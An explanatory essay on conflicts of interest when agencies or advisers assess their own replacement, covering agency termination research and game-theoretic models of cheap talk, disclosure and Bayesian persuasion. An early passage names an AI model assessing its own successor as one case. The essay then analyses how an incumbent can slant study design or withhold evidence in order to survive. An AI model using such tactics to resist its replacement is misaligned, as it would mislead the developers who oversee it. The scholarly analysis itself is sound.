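# Conflict of interest when agencies or advisers assess proposals for their own replacement

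## What is the conflict of interest, and where does it arise?

A minister is thinking of abolishing the agency that licenses taxis and giving the work to a private contractor. She asks the agency for its view, because nobody else knows as much about licensing taxis. The officials who draft the reply stand to lose their jobs if she goes ahead.

Those officials have a conflict of interest because their duty is to give the minister an accurate assessment, but an inaccurate one might serve them better. The same conflict arises whenever someone asks the party doing a job whether another party should do it. Company boards ask executives about takeover bids, clients ask their lawyers whether to bring legal work in-house, and a company that builds AI systems can ask one model to help assess the model that would replace it.

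The *incumbent* is the party that would be replaced, and the *successor* is the body, contractor, person or AI system that would take over. The *decision-maker* decides whether to replace the incumbent, and can be a minister, a legislature, a board, a client or an AI developer. The *assessor* produces the report that informs the decision. The *stake* is what the assessor gains or loses by the decision, which can be pay, a post, a budget, standing or attachment to the work. The conflict arises when the incumbent is also the assessor, or shapes the assessment. The taxi agency is not quite breaking the old legal maxim against judging one's own cause, because it only advises and the minister decides. That makes the arrangement easier to defend and probably easier to overlook.

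### How an incumbent shapes the report

Writing the report is the most visible way to influence it. Readers can see whose name is on the cover and discount accordingly.

An agency can also set the terms of the assessment or choose who writes it. Suppose the taxi agency hires a consultancy. The agency's officials draft the question, and if they ask how licensing could work better, the report won't recommend licensing taxis without the agency. They also pick the firm, which may hope for another contract.

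The agency's influence is hardest to remove when it comes through the data. Even if the minister appointed a panel with no ties to the agency, the panel would still have to ask the agency what it costs to issue a licence. That figure depends on how much of the head office's rent and management time the agency's accountants charge to licensing. Their choice may determine whether the agency or the contractor looks cheaper, and the panel will publish the figure under its own name.

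An agency assessing its own replacement is most obviously biased towards survival, but officials who expect to lose that argument can also push for a successor that suits them. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes how Republicans targeted three science agencies in the US Interior Department after winning Congress. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its personnel and most of its functions. The National Biological Service also ceased to exist as an independent agency, but most of its people and work moved to the third target, the US Geological Survey, which survived. Both agencies would appear on a list of abolished agencies, even though the outcomes for their staff were very different. Lewis does not suggest that anyone at the Service steered the outcome. Still, officials who see abolition coming have a strong reason to recommend a merger that keeps their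 team together, and their report will look candid because it proposes ending their own agency.

### Personal and institutional stakes

Officials assessing a proposal to replace their agency have a personal stake in their salaries and posts and an institutional stake in the agency's budget and mission. The political scientist B. Guy Peters makes this distinction in his introduction to Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (1979, reissued 2018), where he describes budgeting as people defending their organisation's interests while also looking after their own. The two stakes often coincide but can diverge. A director a year from her pension would lose little if the agency were abolished, but she may fight abolition anyway for the sake of an agency she built. Her deputy, who has a job waiting at the contractor, may want the change even though it would ruin the agency.

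The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that part of the institutional stake came from how governments allocate money. Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) quotes his argument from a 1978 article. Traditional budgets fund categories such as personnel, maintenance and supplies, which are fairly easy to change because they aren't tied directly to any programme. Programme budgets fund objectives, so an organisation that depends on the money for an objective cannot admit the objective was a mistake without in effect proposing its own abolition. If he was right, a reform meant to make spending more rational also gave organisations more reason not to assess themselves honestly.

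The economist William Niskanen linked officials' personal stake to their agency's in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, bureaucrats seek the largest possible budget because their pay, perquisites, reputation and power tend to grow with it. The legislature knows roughly what it would pay for a given amount of service, but only the bureau knows what the service costs. The bureau can therefore offer a single take-it-or-leave-it package and enlarge it until the total benefit only just covers the total cost. The early units of service are worth more than they cost, and that surplus covers later units that are worth less than they cost. In the simplest version of the model, where marginal benefit and marginal cost are straight lines, the bureau produces twice the efficient amount.

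The assumption about motives is crude. Many officials would accept a smaller agency with more interesting work, and an official who wanted only a bigger budget would never favour the kind of comfortable merger described above. The assumption about knowledge applies better here.

### Why not leave the incumbent out?

The minister asks the agency's officials for advice because they know things about its costs that she doesn't, but this also lets them mislead her. If she excludes them, she has to rely on people who have never issued a licence, or on the contractor, who knows the work but wants the contract. Excluding the agency removes its bias but also some of the best information, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how large the bias is and how much of the information she could get elsewhere.

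*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models agency lifetimes on two premises. Creating an agency is risky, because it may defy the politicians who set it up or do the job badly while trying to obey them. Ending one is irreversible, and replacing it costs money. A politician therefore has good reason to learn what she can about an agency before ending it, and some of what she learns will come from the agency's own account of its work.

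### Wildavsky's self-evaluating organisation

An agency that could be trusted to judge whether it should be replaced would avoid the conflict. Wildavsky's 1972 essay "The Self-Evaluating Organization" describes such an agency. It would analyse its own programmes and use the analysis to alter or abolish them. Its ideal member would be loyal to a way of solving problems: clarify the goals, work out which mechanisms serve them, model inputs against outputs, and choose the best combination available. The goals would also be open to revision. A taxi agency of this kind might conclude that the city no longer needed taxi licences, tell the minister, and close.

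Wildavsky came to think that evaluation and organisation conflict. Evaluation relates what people do to what they are trying to achieve, and it has to treat every current activity as provisional. An organisation ties its activities to particular programmes and their clients. It has hired people to run the programmes, which those clients have come to rely on. Even well-meant evaluation causes friction, because evaluators have trouble delivering results when programme managers need them, and the managers lose patience.

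Somebody has to bear the burden of change. Wildavsky saw two ways for an organisation to escape it. Leaders can split the organisation into an evaluating part and an administering part, so that the burden of the evaluators' recommendations falls on the lower levels, or they can try to push the burden on to other organisations. In a 1973 essay for *Commentary*, excerpted on Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, he wrote that the standard answer to who should bear it, in public and private life, is "someone else, not me". By his own account, he started out thinking it bad that organisations do not evaluate themselves and ended up wondering why they ever do.

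Staff do not have to lie for a conflict of interest to affect their advice. They may sincerely believe in the programme, having joined because of it and spent years among people who benefit from it. A rule against false statements will not catch statements they sincerely believe. Separating evaluators from administrators also only partly solves the problem. An evaluation unit can report frankly on a single programme because its members keep their jobs when the programme closes, but they would lose those jobs if the whole agency closed.

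For three decades scholars accepted Wildavsky's model because it sounded right. *Toward the Self-Evaluating Organization?* (Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues, 2004) was the first empirical test. The test had a practical motive, because recent British legislation required local authorities to conduct regular, fundamental reviews of their activities, on the assumption that any public organisation could do this. Boyne and colleagues drew from Wildavsky's essay six variables that should affect how much an organisation evaluates itself. In a statistical model, the six together explained 46% of the variation in self-evaluation. Organisations evaluated themselves more where leaders supported it and where employees took part, and less where many sub-units were evaluating at the same time, which would make sense if an organisation can stand only so much questioning at once.

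A figure of 46% is respectable for a social-science model, and it suggests that Wildavsky had identified real conditions for self-evaluation. But the outcome was how much an organisation evaluated itself. An organisation could do this extensively and never recommend closing anything, so the result has little bearing on whether self-evaluations are honest when the evaluator's own future is at stake. The finding on leadership is, if anything, discouraging for the minister. Leaders usually have the most to lose when an agency closes, so their support, which helps ordinary self-evaluation, is likely to be weakest in the case she cares about.

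The World Bank's *Learning from Evaluation* describes a milder form of the same problem. It attributes the organisation's limited learning from self-evaluations to some immediate causes. The evaluations come too late, yield the wrong type of lesson and sometimes rest on weak evidence, while assigning and validating ratings distracts from learning. It attributes these problems to one ultimate cause, which is that learning has taken second place to accountability. People who know that a self-evaluation will lead to a rating have a reason to use it to defend their work, even when no one has threatened to replace them.

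### Do agencies die?

Governments do sometimes abolish agencies, so incumbents have something to fear from a proposal to replace them. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die by comparing the agencies in US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. He found that 27 of the 1923 agencies, or about 15%, had died.

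Lewis objects that Kaufman's method favoured surviving agencies. It missed the death of any agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950, because such an agency appears in neither year's list. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less durable. Lewis used the government's own manual to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had ended by 1997. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article.

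Later work mostly agrees with Lewis. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve articles published since 2000 and concluded that public organisations are "far from immortal". Glor (2013) pooled 21 mortality studies and was surprised to find that the American federal government had the highest average death rate, ahead of private firms. That comparison needs some caution, because it is much easier to tell when a firm has ended than when an agency has.

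All these numbers depend on what counts as termination. Lewis counts an agency as dead if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Greasley and Hanretty, in one of the articles that Kuipers and colleagues review, also count reorganisations and changes of name, and report that 58% of their sample ended within 23 years. James and colleagues use another definition and find that 109 out of 153, or 71%, ended over the same length of time, though Kuipers and colleagues suspect that this definition is biased towards finding discontinuity. Staff can keep their jobs when an agency is renamed but may lose them when it is dissolved. The danger to incumbents is real, but a 59% or 71% rate of "termination" overstates how often people lose their posts.

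Evidence on why agencies are terminated casts doubt on the idea that better assessments will lead to better decisions. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation, and by 236% when unified control of government passed from one party to the other. Among the British agencies that James and colleagues studied, performance against targets was not associated with the risk of termination, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

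People who agree on an agency's faults may still disagree about whether to replace it. When congressional investigators examined the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, in 1950 and 1951, both parties accepted that outsiders had too much influence over its loans, but Democrats mainly wanted to reorganise it and Republicans wanted to abolish it. An agency can also suffer for its candour. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, and Lewis lists several grievances against it, including that it had published cotton price forecasts that some members of Congress did not like.

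## Why can a report from an interested assessor carry little information?

Suppose the minister ignores politics and only wants to make the right decision about the taxi agency. She thinks it 30% likely that keeping the agency is better than giving its work to the contractor. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, so she will abolish the agency unless that probability rises to at least 50%. At exactly 50% she has no preference, but suppose she then keeps the agency. Without a report, she abolishes it and has a 70% chance of being right. The officials know which option is better, but they want the agency to survive either way.

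How much a decision-maker can learn from an interested assessor depends on whether the assessor can only make claims, has evidence the decision-maker can check, or is in charge of designing the study.

### Claims the minister cannot check

*Cheap talk* is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the recipient cannot check. The agency's letter claiming that it licenses taxis better than the contractor would is cheap talk if the minister cannot test the claim.

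Suppose she believed such letters. The agency would then send one whether or not the claim was true, because the letter would save it in both cases. Knowing this, she works out the probability that keeping the agency is better, given that she has received the letter:

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

The letter leaves her where she started, and she abolishes the agency.

The agency also loses, because even when it is better than the contractor, it cannot prove this just by saying so. If she could rely on it to tell the truth, it would survive in the 30% of cases where it deserves to, instead of never, and she would always decide correctly. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows more generally that when the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is, cheap talk leads to an efficient outcome only if the sender is certain to get its favourite action.

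An adviser with a known motive can still be informative if the adviser doesn't mind which of several messages the listener believes. Suppose an agency runs both licensing and vehicle inspections, and the minister will close one of them. If the agency's director would regret either loss equally, the director has no reason to lie about which the agency does worse. Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied cheap talk about several things at once, but Diehl and Kuzmics showed in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) that no informative equilibrium in that class of models survives even slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences. A minister who suspects that the director would rather keep inspections may therefore be right to ignore the comparison too.

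### When interests partly overlap

Most officials care somewhat about doing the job well, so their interests partly overlap with the minister's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this situation. A better-informed sender advises a receiver, whose action affects them both. In equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible truths into bands and reports only which band the truth lies in.

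Suppose the minister has decided to keep the agency and wants to know how many of its 100 staff it needs. She considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The officials always want ten more than the agency needs, and each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the number she chooses and the number that side wants. She can't rely on an exact figure from the officials. If she believed it, they would ask for 50 people when the agency needed 40, and if she subtracted ten, they would ask for 60.

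The minister can learn something from a coarse report. The agency tells her only whether it needs fewer or more than 30 people, and she gives it the middle of that band, 15 or 65. An agency that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from both, so it has no preference between the two reports. An agency that needs fewer prefers 15, and one that needs more prefers 65, so neither gains by lying.

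If the officials wanted only two extra people, they could credibly report one of five bands, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If they wanted 25 or more, they could tell her nothing. The bands widen towards the top, so the agency is vaguest when it asks for the most staff. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences get closer, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium.

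A choice between keeping and abolishing an agency leaves less room for bands, but shared interests still matter. Suppose the minister thinks the officials may be honest and report the truth, but will otherwise recommend keeping the agency regardless. They will then recommend keeping it whenever that is right, which has a probability of 0.3, and also when abolishing it is right, which has a probability of 0.7, if they are dishonest. Their recommendation raises her probability that keeping is right to at least 50% only if 0.7 times the chance of dishonesty is no more than 0.3, so the chance of honesty must be at least 4/7, or about 57%. If she puts that chance at 55%, she should disregard their advice even though she thinks they are probably honest.

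Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* relaxes the assumption that lying has no consequences for the liar. An official who would feel ashamed of lying, or who might lose her pension if caught, is no longer engaged in pure cheap talk. She tells the truth if those consequences outweigh what survival is worth to her. Severance pay could have the same effect by making survival worth less.

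Reputation is weaker protection against biased advice when an agency is assessing its own replacement. An adviser who will be giving advice for years has reason to preserve her credibility, and *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) models advice of this kind. It assumes that the question comes up afresh each period and that both sides can essentially see afterwards what strategy the other followed. Neither assumption fits abolition well, because an agency that loses won't need credibility for later reports, and a minister who abolishes it never sees how it would have performed.

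### Evidence the minister can check

Some of what the agency knows is easy to verify, such as an audited count of the licences it has issued. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both analyse a seller who can withhold information but cannot lie.

Grossman's example is a box that could hold anything from no apples to 100. If the seller states that it contains at least six, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If the seller states nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller with the best box has a reason to reveal what it holds. That lowers the buyer's estimate of the remaining boxes, which gives the seller with the next best box a reason to do the same. Economists call this process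 *unravelling*.

Now suppose the taxi agency has a study that establishes which option is better. It can publish or withhold the study, but it cannot change the findings. An agency with a favourable study will publish it, since that will save the agency. If the agency publishes nothing, the minister infers that the study was unfavourable, and her probability that keeping the agency is better falls from 30% to zero. She decides correctly every time, and the agency survives 30% of the time. The officials are as biased as they were when they could only write letters, but their bias no longer prevents her from learning which option is better.

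The result needs strong assumptions, which both papers state openly. Milgrom's buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", which is reasonable only because she can detect concealment. Milgrom says she can in effect verify the seller's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Grossman assumes that checking costs nothing. He contrasts facts that can be checked, such as where a doctor trained, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because it isn't clear what "best" means. An agency's claims about its experience, or about the trust it has built with drivers, seem more like the boast.

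Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, up to the buyer's limit, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is more favourable than the worst one reported. Suppose the agency has forty performance indicators on comparable scales and puts five in its summary. The minister should assume that the other thirty-five are no better than the weakest of the five, though probably few people read a summary that way.

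### When there may be no study

Officials may publish no evidence because they have none. Milgrom suggested modelling the amount of information a seller holds as random and impossible to verify, but he didn't pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the model that other economists took from Dye's work. The sender may have no evidence, and a sender with evidence can either disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none. Unravelling then fails because a sender without evidence cannot prove that it has none.

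Suppose the taxi agency has a study half the time and publishes it only if it is favourable. The minister can hear nothing for three reasons:

- Keeping the agency is right, but it has no study: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- Keeping it is wrong, and it has no study: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- Keeping it is wrong, and it has hidden the study: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

If the agency stays silent, the probability that keeping it is right is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. Silence still counts against the agency, but much less than when she knew a study existed. She abolishes the agency after silence and keeps it after a favourable study. This rule makes her right 85% of the time. She is wrong only when she abolishes a good agency that had no study to show.

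Hiding an unfavourable study gains the agency nothing here, because the minister would abolish it anyway. Hiding one helps when she starts out more sympathetic. If she first thought it 70% likely that keeping the agency was right, silence would lower that only to 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54%, and she would keep it. With a study available half the time, hiding works whenever her initial probability is at least two-thirds. Incumbents that ministers already trust are therefore best placed to suppress evidence.

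Her inference also depends heavily on how likely a study is to exist. If agencies like this one had a study 90% of the time, silence would lower the original 30% to about 4%, but if they had one 10% of the time, the drop would be only to about 28%. A minister who doesn't know which studies her agencies have commissioned can't tell how suspicious to be of silence.

An agency may have an innocent reason for not releasing a study, such as confidential data about taxi firms. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this case and the missing study as versions of one problem, in which the sender faces a disclosure cost that the receiver can only guess at. It finds that senders disclose more when such frictions are lower and when the facts are more uncertain. Under some conditions, they disclose everything despite the cost.

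### When the agency designs the study

So far the study's design has been fixed, but an agency that hires consultants can also draft their question. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who chooses the design and must report the result honestly, but need not know the truth beforehand. In its main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The same numbers apply to the taxi agency.

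The agency's best design always favours keeping the agency when keeping is right. When keeping is wrong, it still favours keeping it 3 times in 7. This gives three possibilities:

- Keeping is right and the study favours it: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.
- Keeping is wrong and the study favours it: 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3.
- Keeping is wrong and the study favours abolition: 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4.

The study favours keeping the agency 60% of the time, and keeping it is right in half of those cases. After a favourable result, the minister therefore puts the chance that keeping it is right at 0.3 / 0.6, or exactly 50%, and she keeps it. The agency survives 60% of the time, even though she knew from the start that the chance that keeping it was right was only 30%, and that the officials had designed the study to save themselves.

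She decides correctly in the first and third cases, so she is right 0.3 + 0.4 = 70% of the time. This is no better than she would do without the study, so the report does not help her decide, even though it states its own results accurately.

The fraction 3/7 is the highest rate at which the study can favour a poor agency and still persuade the minister. If the rate were 4/7, a favourable result would raise her estimate of the chance that the agency is good only to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%, and she would ignore it. If the rate were below 3/7, the agency would be less likely to survive. To approximate this design, the officials need a test that a good agency is sure to pass and a poor one passes fairly often. They might ask the consultants whether most applicants receive their licences within the legal time limit.

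Under this design, a finding in favour of abolition is completely reliable because a good agency never receives one. That reliability comes from the test and doesn't carry over to officials who recommend their own abolition in a letter.

A graph of the agency's payoff against p, the minister's probability that keeping the agency is right, gives the same result. The payoff is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 1 when p is 0.5 or more, so the graph is a single step. A study can lead the minister to one of several beliefs, and their average, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the belief she started with. Here 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The agency's expected payoff is the same weighted average of its payoffs at those beliefs, so the agency can reach any point on a straight line between two points on the graph. For p below 0.5, the highest such line runs from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5. Its height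 is 2p, which is 0.6 when p is 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the curve formed by the highest such lines the concave closure.

The agency cannot use these lines if its report is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to choose its message. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) summarises a result by Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) for senders who want the same thing whatever the truth is. The most such a sender can obtain is the *quasiconcave envelope* of its payoff, the lowest curve that lies on or above the payoff and never rises after falling. The agency's step never falls, so the envelope is the step itself, which is zero at p = 0.3. The agency would never send the message that leads to abolition, so the minister would not believe the other one. The agency would therefore lose its whole gain of 0.6 if its officials could rewrite the consultants' conclusions.

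| What the agency can do | Agency survives | Minister decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Make claims she cannot check | 0% | 70% |
| Publish or hide a study she knows it has | 30% | 100% |
| Publish or hide a study it has half the time | 15% | 85% |
| Design a study whose result it must report | 60% | 70% |

The agency does best by designing the study, which suggests that a minister worried about bias should pay at least as much attention to the terms of reference as to the final text. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that, with the same preferences and starting beliefs, no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than the one in their model. The agency therefore can't expect to do better than 60% unless the minister makes a mistake.

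### How realistic is the honest study?

The model assumes that the minister sees the design and that the agency cannot distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is reasonable in some settings. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want major medical journals to consider it. An agency under review often has more freedom, and may be able to negotiate over the wording of a draft, or run a small pilot and not mention it if it goes badly. If the minister can't see any of this, her situation is closer to the cases of cheap talk or the missing study.

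Making the agency's research more visible can backfire, though. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that the receiver can be worse off when she watches the sender gather evidence than when the sender gathers it in secret. Openness may give the sender the commitment that makes a slanted study persuasive.

The agency may not need to commit to a study, because the minister has only two options. Unravelling requires someone in every group to want to stand out from it, and *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that in many settings nobody does. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers who choose among a few options, as a policymaker might, and finds conditions under which the sender does as well by withholding facts as by committing to a study.

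Consider an example with ten equally likely situations, in three of which keeping the agency is right. The officials know which situation they are in and can prove any true statement about it. They tell the minister only that it is one of a particular six, the three where keeping the agency is right and three where it is wrong. The probability that keeping it is right is now 3/6 for her, and she keeps it. In the three situations where the agency deserves to survive, the officials could prove it, but they have no reason to because she is keeping the agency anyway. In the other four of the ten situations, they cannot truthfully make the statement, and she abolishes the agency. The agency again survives 60% of the time, without anyone designing a study or lying. A claim that the agency has "met or nearly met" its targets could work in the same way.

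The minister can protect herself by assuming the worst whenever a statement is vague. Deserving agencies would then have to be precise, and she would again decide correctly every time. Both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends a good deal on what the officials expect her to accept.

### What changes the numbers

The agency gains partly because the minister must keep all of it or none. Suppose instead that she could keep part of it, that the share she thought best was proportional to her probability, and that the officials valued each part equally. No study could then raise the share they expected to keep, because her probability after any study would still average 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a related case in which a lobbyist funds research to influence a politician who can choose any point on a scale. The lobbyist funds either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how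 closely its interests follow the politician's. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this result is hard to reconcile with the observation that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. As possible explanations, they suggest that the audience isn't fully rational, that lobbyists distort results afterwards, or that real payoffs differ from those in the example. All of these could also apply to agencies.

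The model also gives the two sides the same starting belief, but officials usually think better of their agency than the minister does. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* extends the analysis to people who start from different beliefs. Suppose the officials think it 80% likely that keeping the agency is right. They would expect a fully revealing study to save the agency 80% of the time, and the slanted design to save it 0.8 + 0.2 × 3/7, or about 89% of the time. They would therefore expect to gain about 9 percentage points by slanting the study, compared with 30 if they shared the minister's view. Officials who sincerely believe in their agency thus have less reason to slant a study than those who share the minister's doubts, even though their letters are no more informative.

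A minister who demands stronger proof gets a better study. If she could commit herself to abolishing the agency unless she was at least 75% sure it should be kept, the study could wrongly favour an agency that should be abolished at most 1 time in 7. She would then make the right decision 90% of the time instead of 70%. If she could commit to requiring certainty, the agency's best choice would be a study that fully revealed the truth. Such commitments are hard to keep, because a study that left her 60% sure would tempt her to keep the agency. If she were instead willing to keep it at 40%, the study could wrongly favour it 9 times in 14. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that in their model, unlike in earlier work on strategic communication, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce the information communicated.

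She can also look for a second source, and even weak independent evidence is valuable after a favourable study, because the study leaves her exactly undecided. Suppose she can order a spot check that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Without the study, the check would be useless, because a favourable result would raise her confidence in the agency from 30% to only 39% and she would still abolish it. After a favourable study, following the check makes her right 60% of the time instead of 50%, which raises her overall accuracy from 70% to 76%. This assumes that the officials didn't expect the check, since they would otherwise have designed the study with it in mind.

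## What do agencies do when someone proposes to abolish them?

In these models, officials care only about keeping their agency, and they advise a minister who hasn't yet decided whether to abolish it. Real officials may care about other things too, and they often learn of a plan to abolish their agency just before ministers announce it.

In May 2010 a new British coalition government began reviewing 264 types of public body. Five months later it proposed to abolish, merge or otherwise reform 165 of them. In *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform*, Dommett and Skelcher (2014) followed 12 of the 165 until March 2013. They conducted 70 interviews, 23 with chairs and chief executives of public bodies, 14 with parliamentarians closely involved in the debates, and the rest with civil servants and the minister responsible for the reforms.

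Ten of the 12 faced abolition. Ministers intended to keep and reform the other two, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Forestry Commissioners.

| Body | Work | Outside support | Position in March 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Justice Board | Overseeing youth justice | Strong | Kept |
| Security Industry Authority | Regulating private security | Strong | Kept |
| Chief Coroner | Overseeing coroners | Strong | Kept |
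| Human Tissue Authority | Regulating the storage and use of human tissue | Partial | Original plan dropped, merger under review |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | Regulating fertility clinics | Weak | Original plan dropped, merger under review |
| Forestry Commissioners | Promoting forestry | Strong | Reform under way |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Reducing discrimination | Partial | Reform under way |
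| UK Film Council | Promoting the film industry | Strong | Abolished |
| Museums, Libraries and Archives Council | Improving museums, libraries and archives | Weak | Abolished |
| Consumer Focus | Championing consumers | Weak | Abolition under way |
| Audit Commission | Supervising local government audit | Partial | Draft abolition law published |
| Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council | Monitoring tribunals | Unclear | Abolition law before Parliament |

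Ministers had therefore given up on abolishing five of the ten, at least temporarily. Dommett and Skelcher picked the 12 to cover different proposals and different responses, so the survival of five out of ten is weak evidence about the other 153. They report that the government had reformed most of the 165 within three years.

### Three ways to respond

Dommett and Skelcher identify three strategies, which most of the bodies combined or switched between.

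An agency acting as a *technical expert* uses its greater knowledge of the work to find faults in the plan. Civil servants had reviewed so many bodies so quickly that they sometimes didn't know exactly what a body did or who relied on it. For instance, the ministry responsible for the Security Industry Authority had not fully understood that security firms themselves had lobbied for a regulator. Consumer Focus offered to give up its taxpayer-funded work but argued for special treatment of its levy-funded technical work.

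An agency acting as a *network node* leaves its allies to argue publicly against its abolition and may supply them with information. The Youth Justice Board had close relationships with police chiefs, magistrates and children's charities, and it worked with members of the House of Lords who opposed its abolition.

A *marginal adaptor* decides that ministers will not back down and helps them carry out the reform while asking for small changes. The Museums, Libraries and Archives Council promised its ministry not to protest publicly, and concentrated on moving its most useful work elsewhere.

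In one case, six weeks after ministers announced an agency's reform, civil servants asked the agency to report on the implications. The agency had a clear conflict of interest. Ministers had also committed themselves in public, so if the agency wanted to change their minds, it had to give them a reason to retreat. Admitting to a practical difficulty that nobody had noticed would embarrass them less than admitting to a mistake of principle. The agency therefore had a reason to present its whole case as a matter of feasibility, which was also the kind of argument the ministry was least able to check.

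### Supporters, warning and commitment

Outside supporters seem to have mattered most. Ministers withdrew their proposals completely in three cases, and all three bodies had strong support. One was the office of Chief Coroner, which had no incumbent at the time to write a self-serving report or lobby for its survival. MPs, peers, pressure groups and members of the public still saved it.

Ministers closed the UK Film Council despite protests from the public and the industry, while the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority survived without much support. The tribunals council is harder to classify, because Dommett and Skelcher describe it as highly embedded among its supporters in one passage and as lacking their support in another. They attribute its failure to survive largely to timing. Ministers had already given way over the Youth Justice Board and the Chief Coroner, and another retreat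 would have made the whole programme look weak.

Advance notice gives an agency time to prepare its supporters. The Security Industry Authority learned of the plan through leaks several weeks early and warned people in the industry to watch what was happening. The Equality and Human Rights Commission used its advance notice to tidy up its management and publicise its work, creating what one interviewee called "a sort of wall of noise". The Audit Commission's board heard only a few hours before the public did. But the Human Tissue Authority had no advance notice either, and ministers still dropped their plan to break it up.

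Ministerial commitment also varied. The minister responsible for the Audit Commission wanted citizens to examine council spending for themselves and regarded central oversight as intrusive, so technical objections were unlikely to move him. Ministers told the Film Council from the start that its abolition was not negotiable. They clearly intended to abolish the Youth Justice Board too, but it survived. Commitment is also hard to judge separately from the result, because a minister who retreats looks less committed afterwards.

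Twelve cases are too few to separate these influences, and Dommett and Skelcher leave it to later research to establish which strategies work. None of the three influences measures how well a body did its job, though supporters may value a body for doing its job well.

### Were the bodies looking after themselves?

Dommett and Skelcher reject the idea that the chairs were simply defending their positions. Chairs and chief executives told them that a government was entitled to abolish public bodies, and that it would be wrong to "spend public money, fighting public money". The chairs typically had established reputations in business or public service and did not depend on the pay, and one said he could leave if he needed to.

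They also seemed to care more about the work than about the organisation. The chair of the tribunals council argued that someone independent should continue to oversee tribunals, but not that it had to be his council. He proposed principles for a replacement, and the government adopted some of them, including an independent chair, for the advisory forum that succeeded the council. He later assured a minister in writing that he had not contacted the parliamentary committee examining the abolition, apart from submitting written evidence.

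Other bodies behaved differently in private. One interviewee described scrupulously supporting government policy in public while pushing an alternative in private "as hard as we possibly could". The Audit Commission also tried to influence the plans privately. One of the Youth Justice Board's defenders said the Board was "comfortable with us saving them, or trying to save them". An interviewee at another body refused to do this, seeing no point in telling the government one thing while encouraging third parties to say another.

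The chairs may have lobbied privately for the sake of the people who used their services, so the lobbying doesn't prove that they were selfish. But the evidence for their motives comes largely from the chairs themselves, and people rarely admit to an interviewer that they were trying to keep their jobs. Public restraint could also be tactical. The Youth Justice Board believed that a body seen to be "playing politics" would not survive, so a board that cared only about survival would have shown the same restraint.

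Even if an agency's chair doesn't need the money, its chief executive and several hundred staff may, and they are likely to prepare much of the material the chair presents. Defending the agency's function often protects their jobs too, because staff may move with the work, as most of the National Biological Service's staff did. An agency would give better evidence of disinterest if it asked a minister to give its work to a body that would not hire its staff. The chair of the tribunals council came closest to doing this.

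This custom of restraint also makes silence less informative than in the disclosure models. If a chair stays quiet because he thinks public opposition is improper, a minister learns very little from the silence.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The US Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to protect the public from powerful railway companies, and later gave it authority over road haulage. *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue, 2024) traces its decline. From the 1970s Congress removed much of its authority, and its staff fell from 2,344 in 1960 to 608 in 1994. In 1971 a presidential advisory council proposed merging it into a new transport regulator, and a national study commission made a similar proposal in 1979. President Reagan later called for its abolition. The ICC's leaders opposed these efforts, as did the industries it regulated and the chairs of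 the congressional committees that oversaw it.

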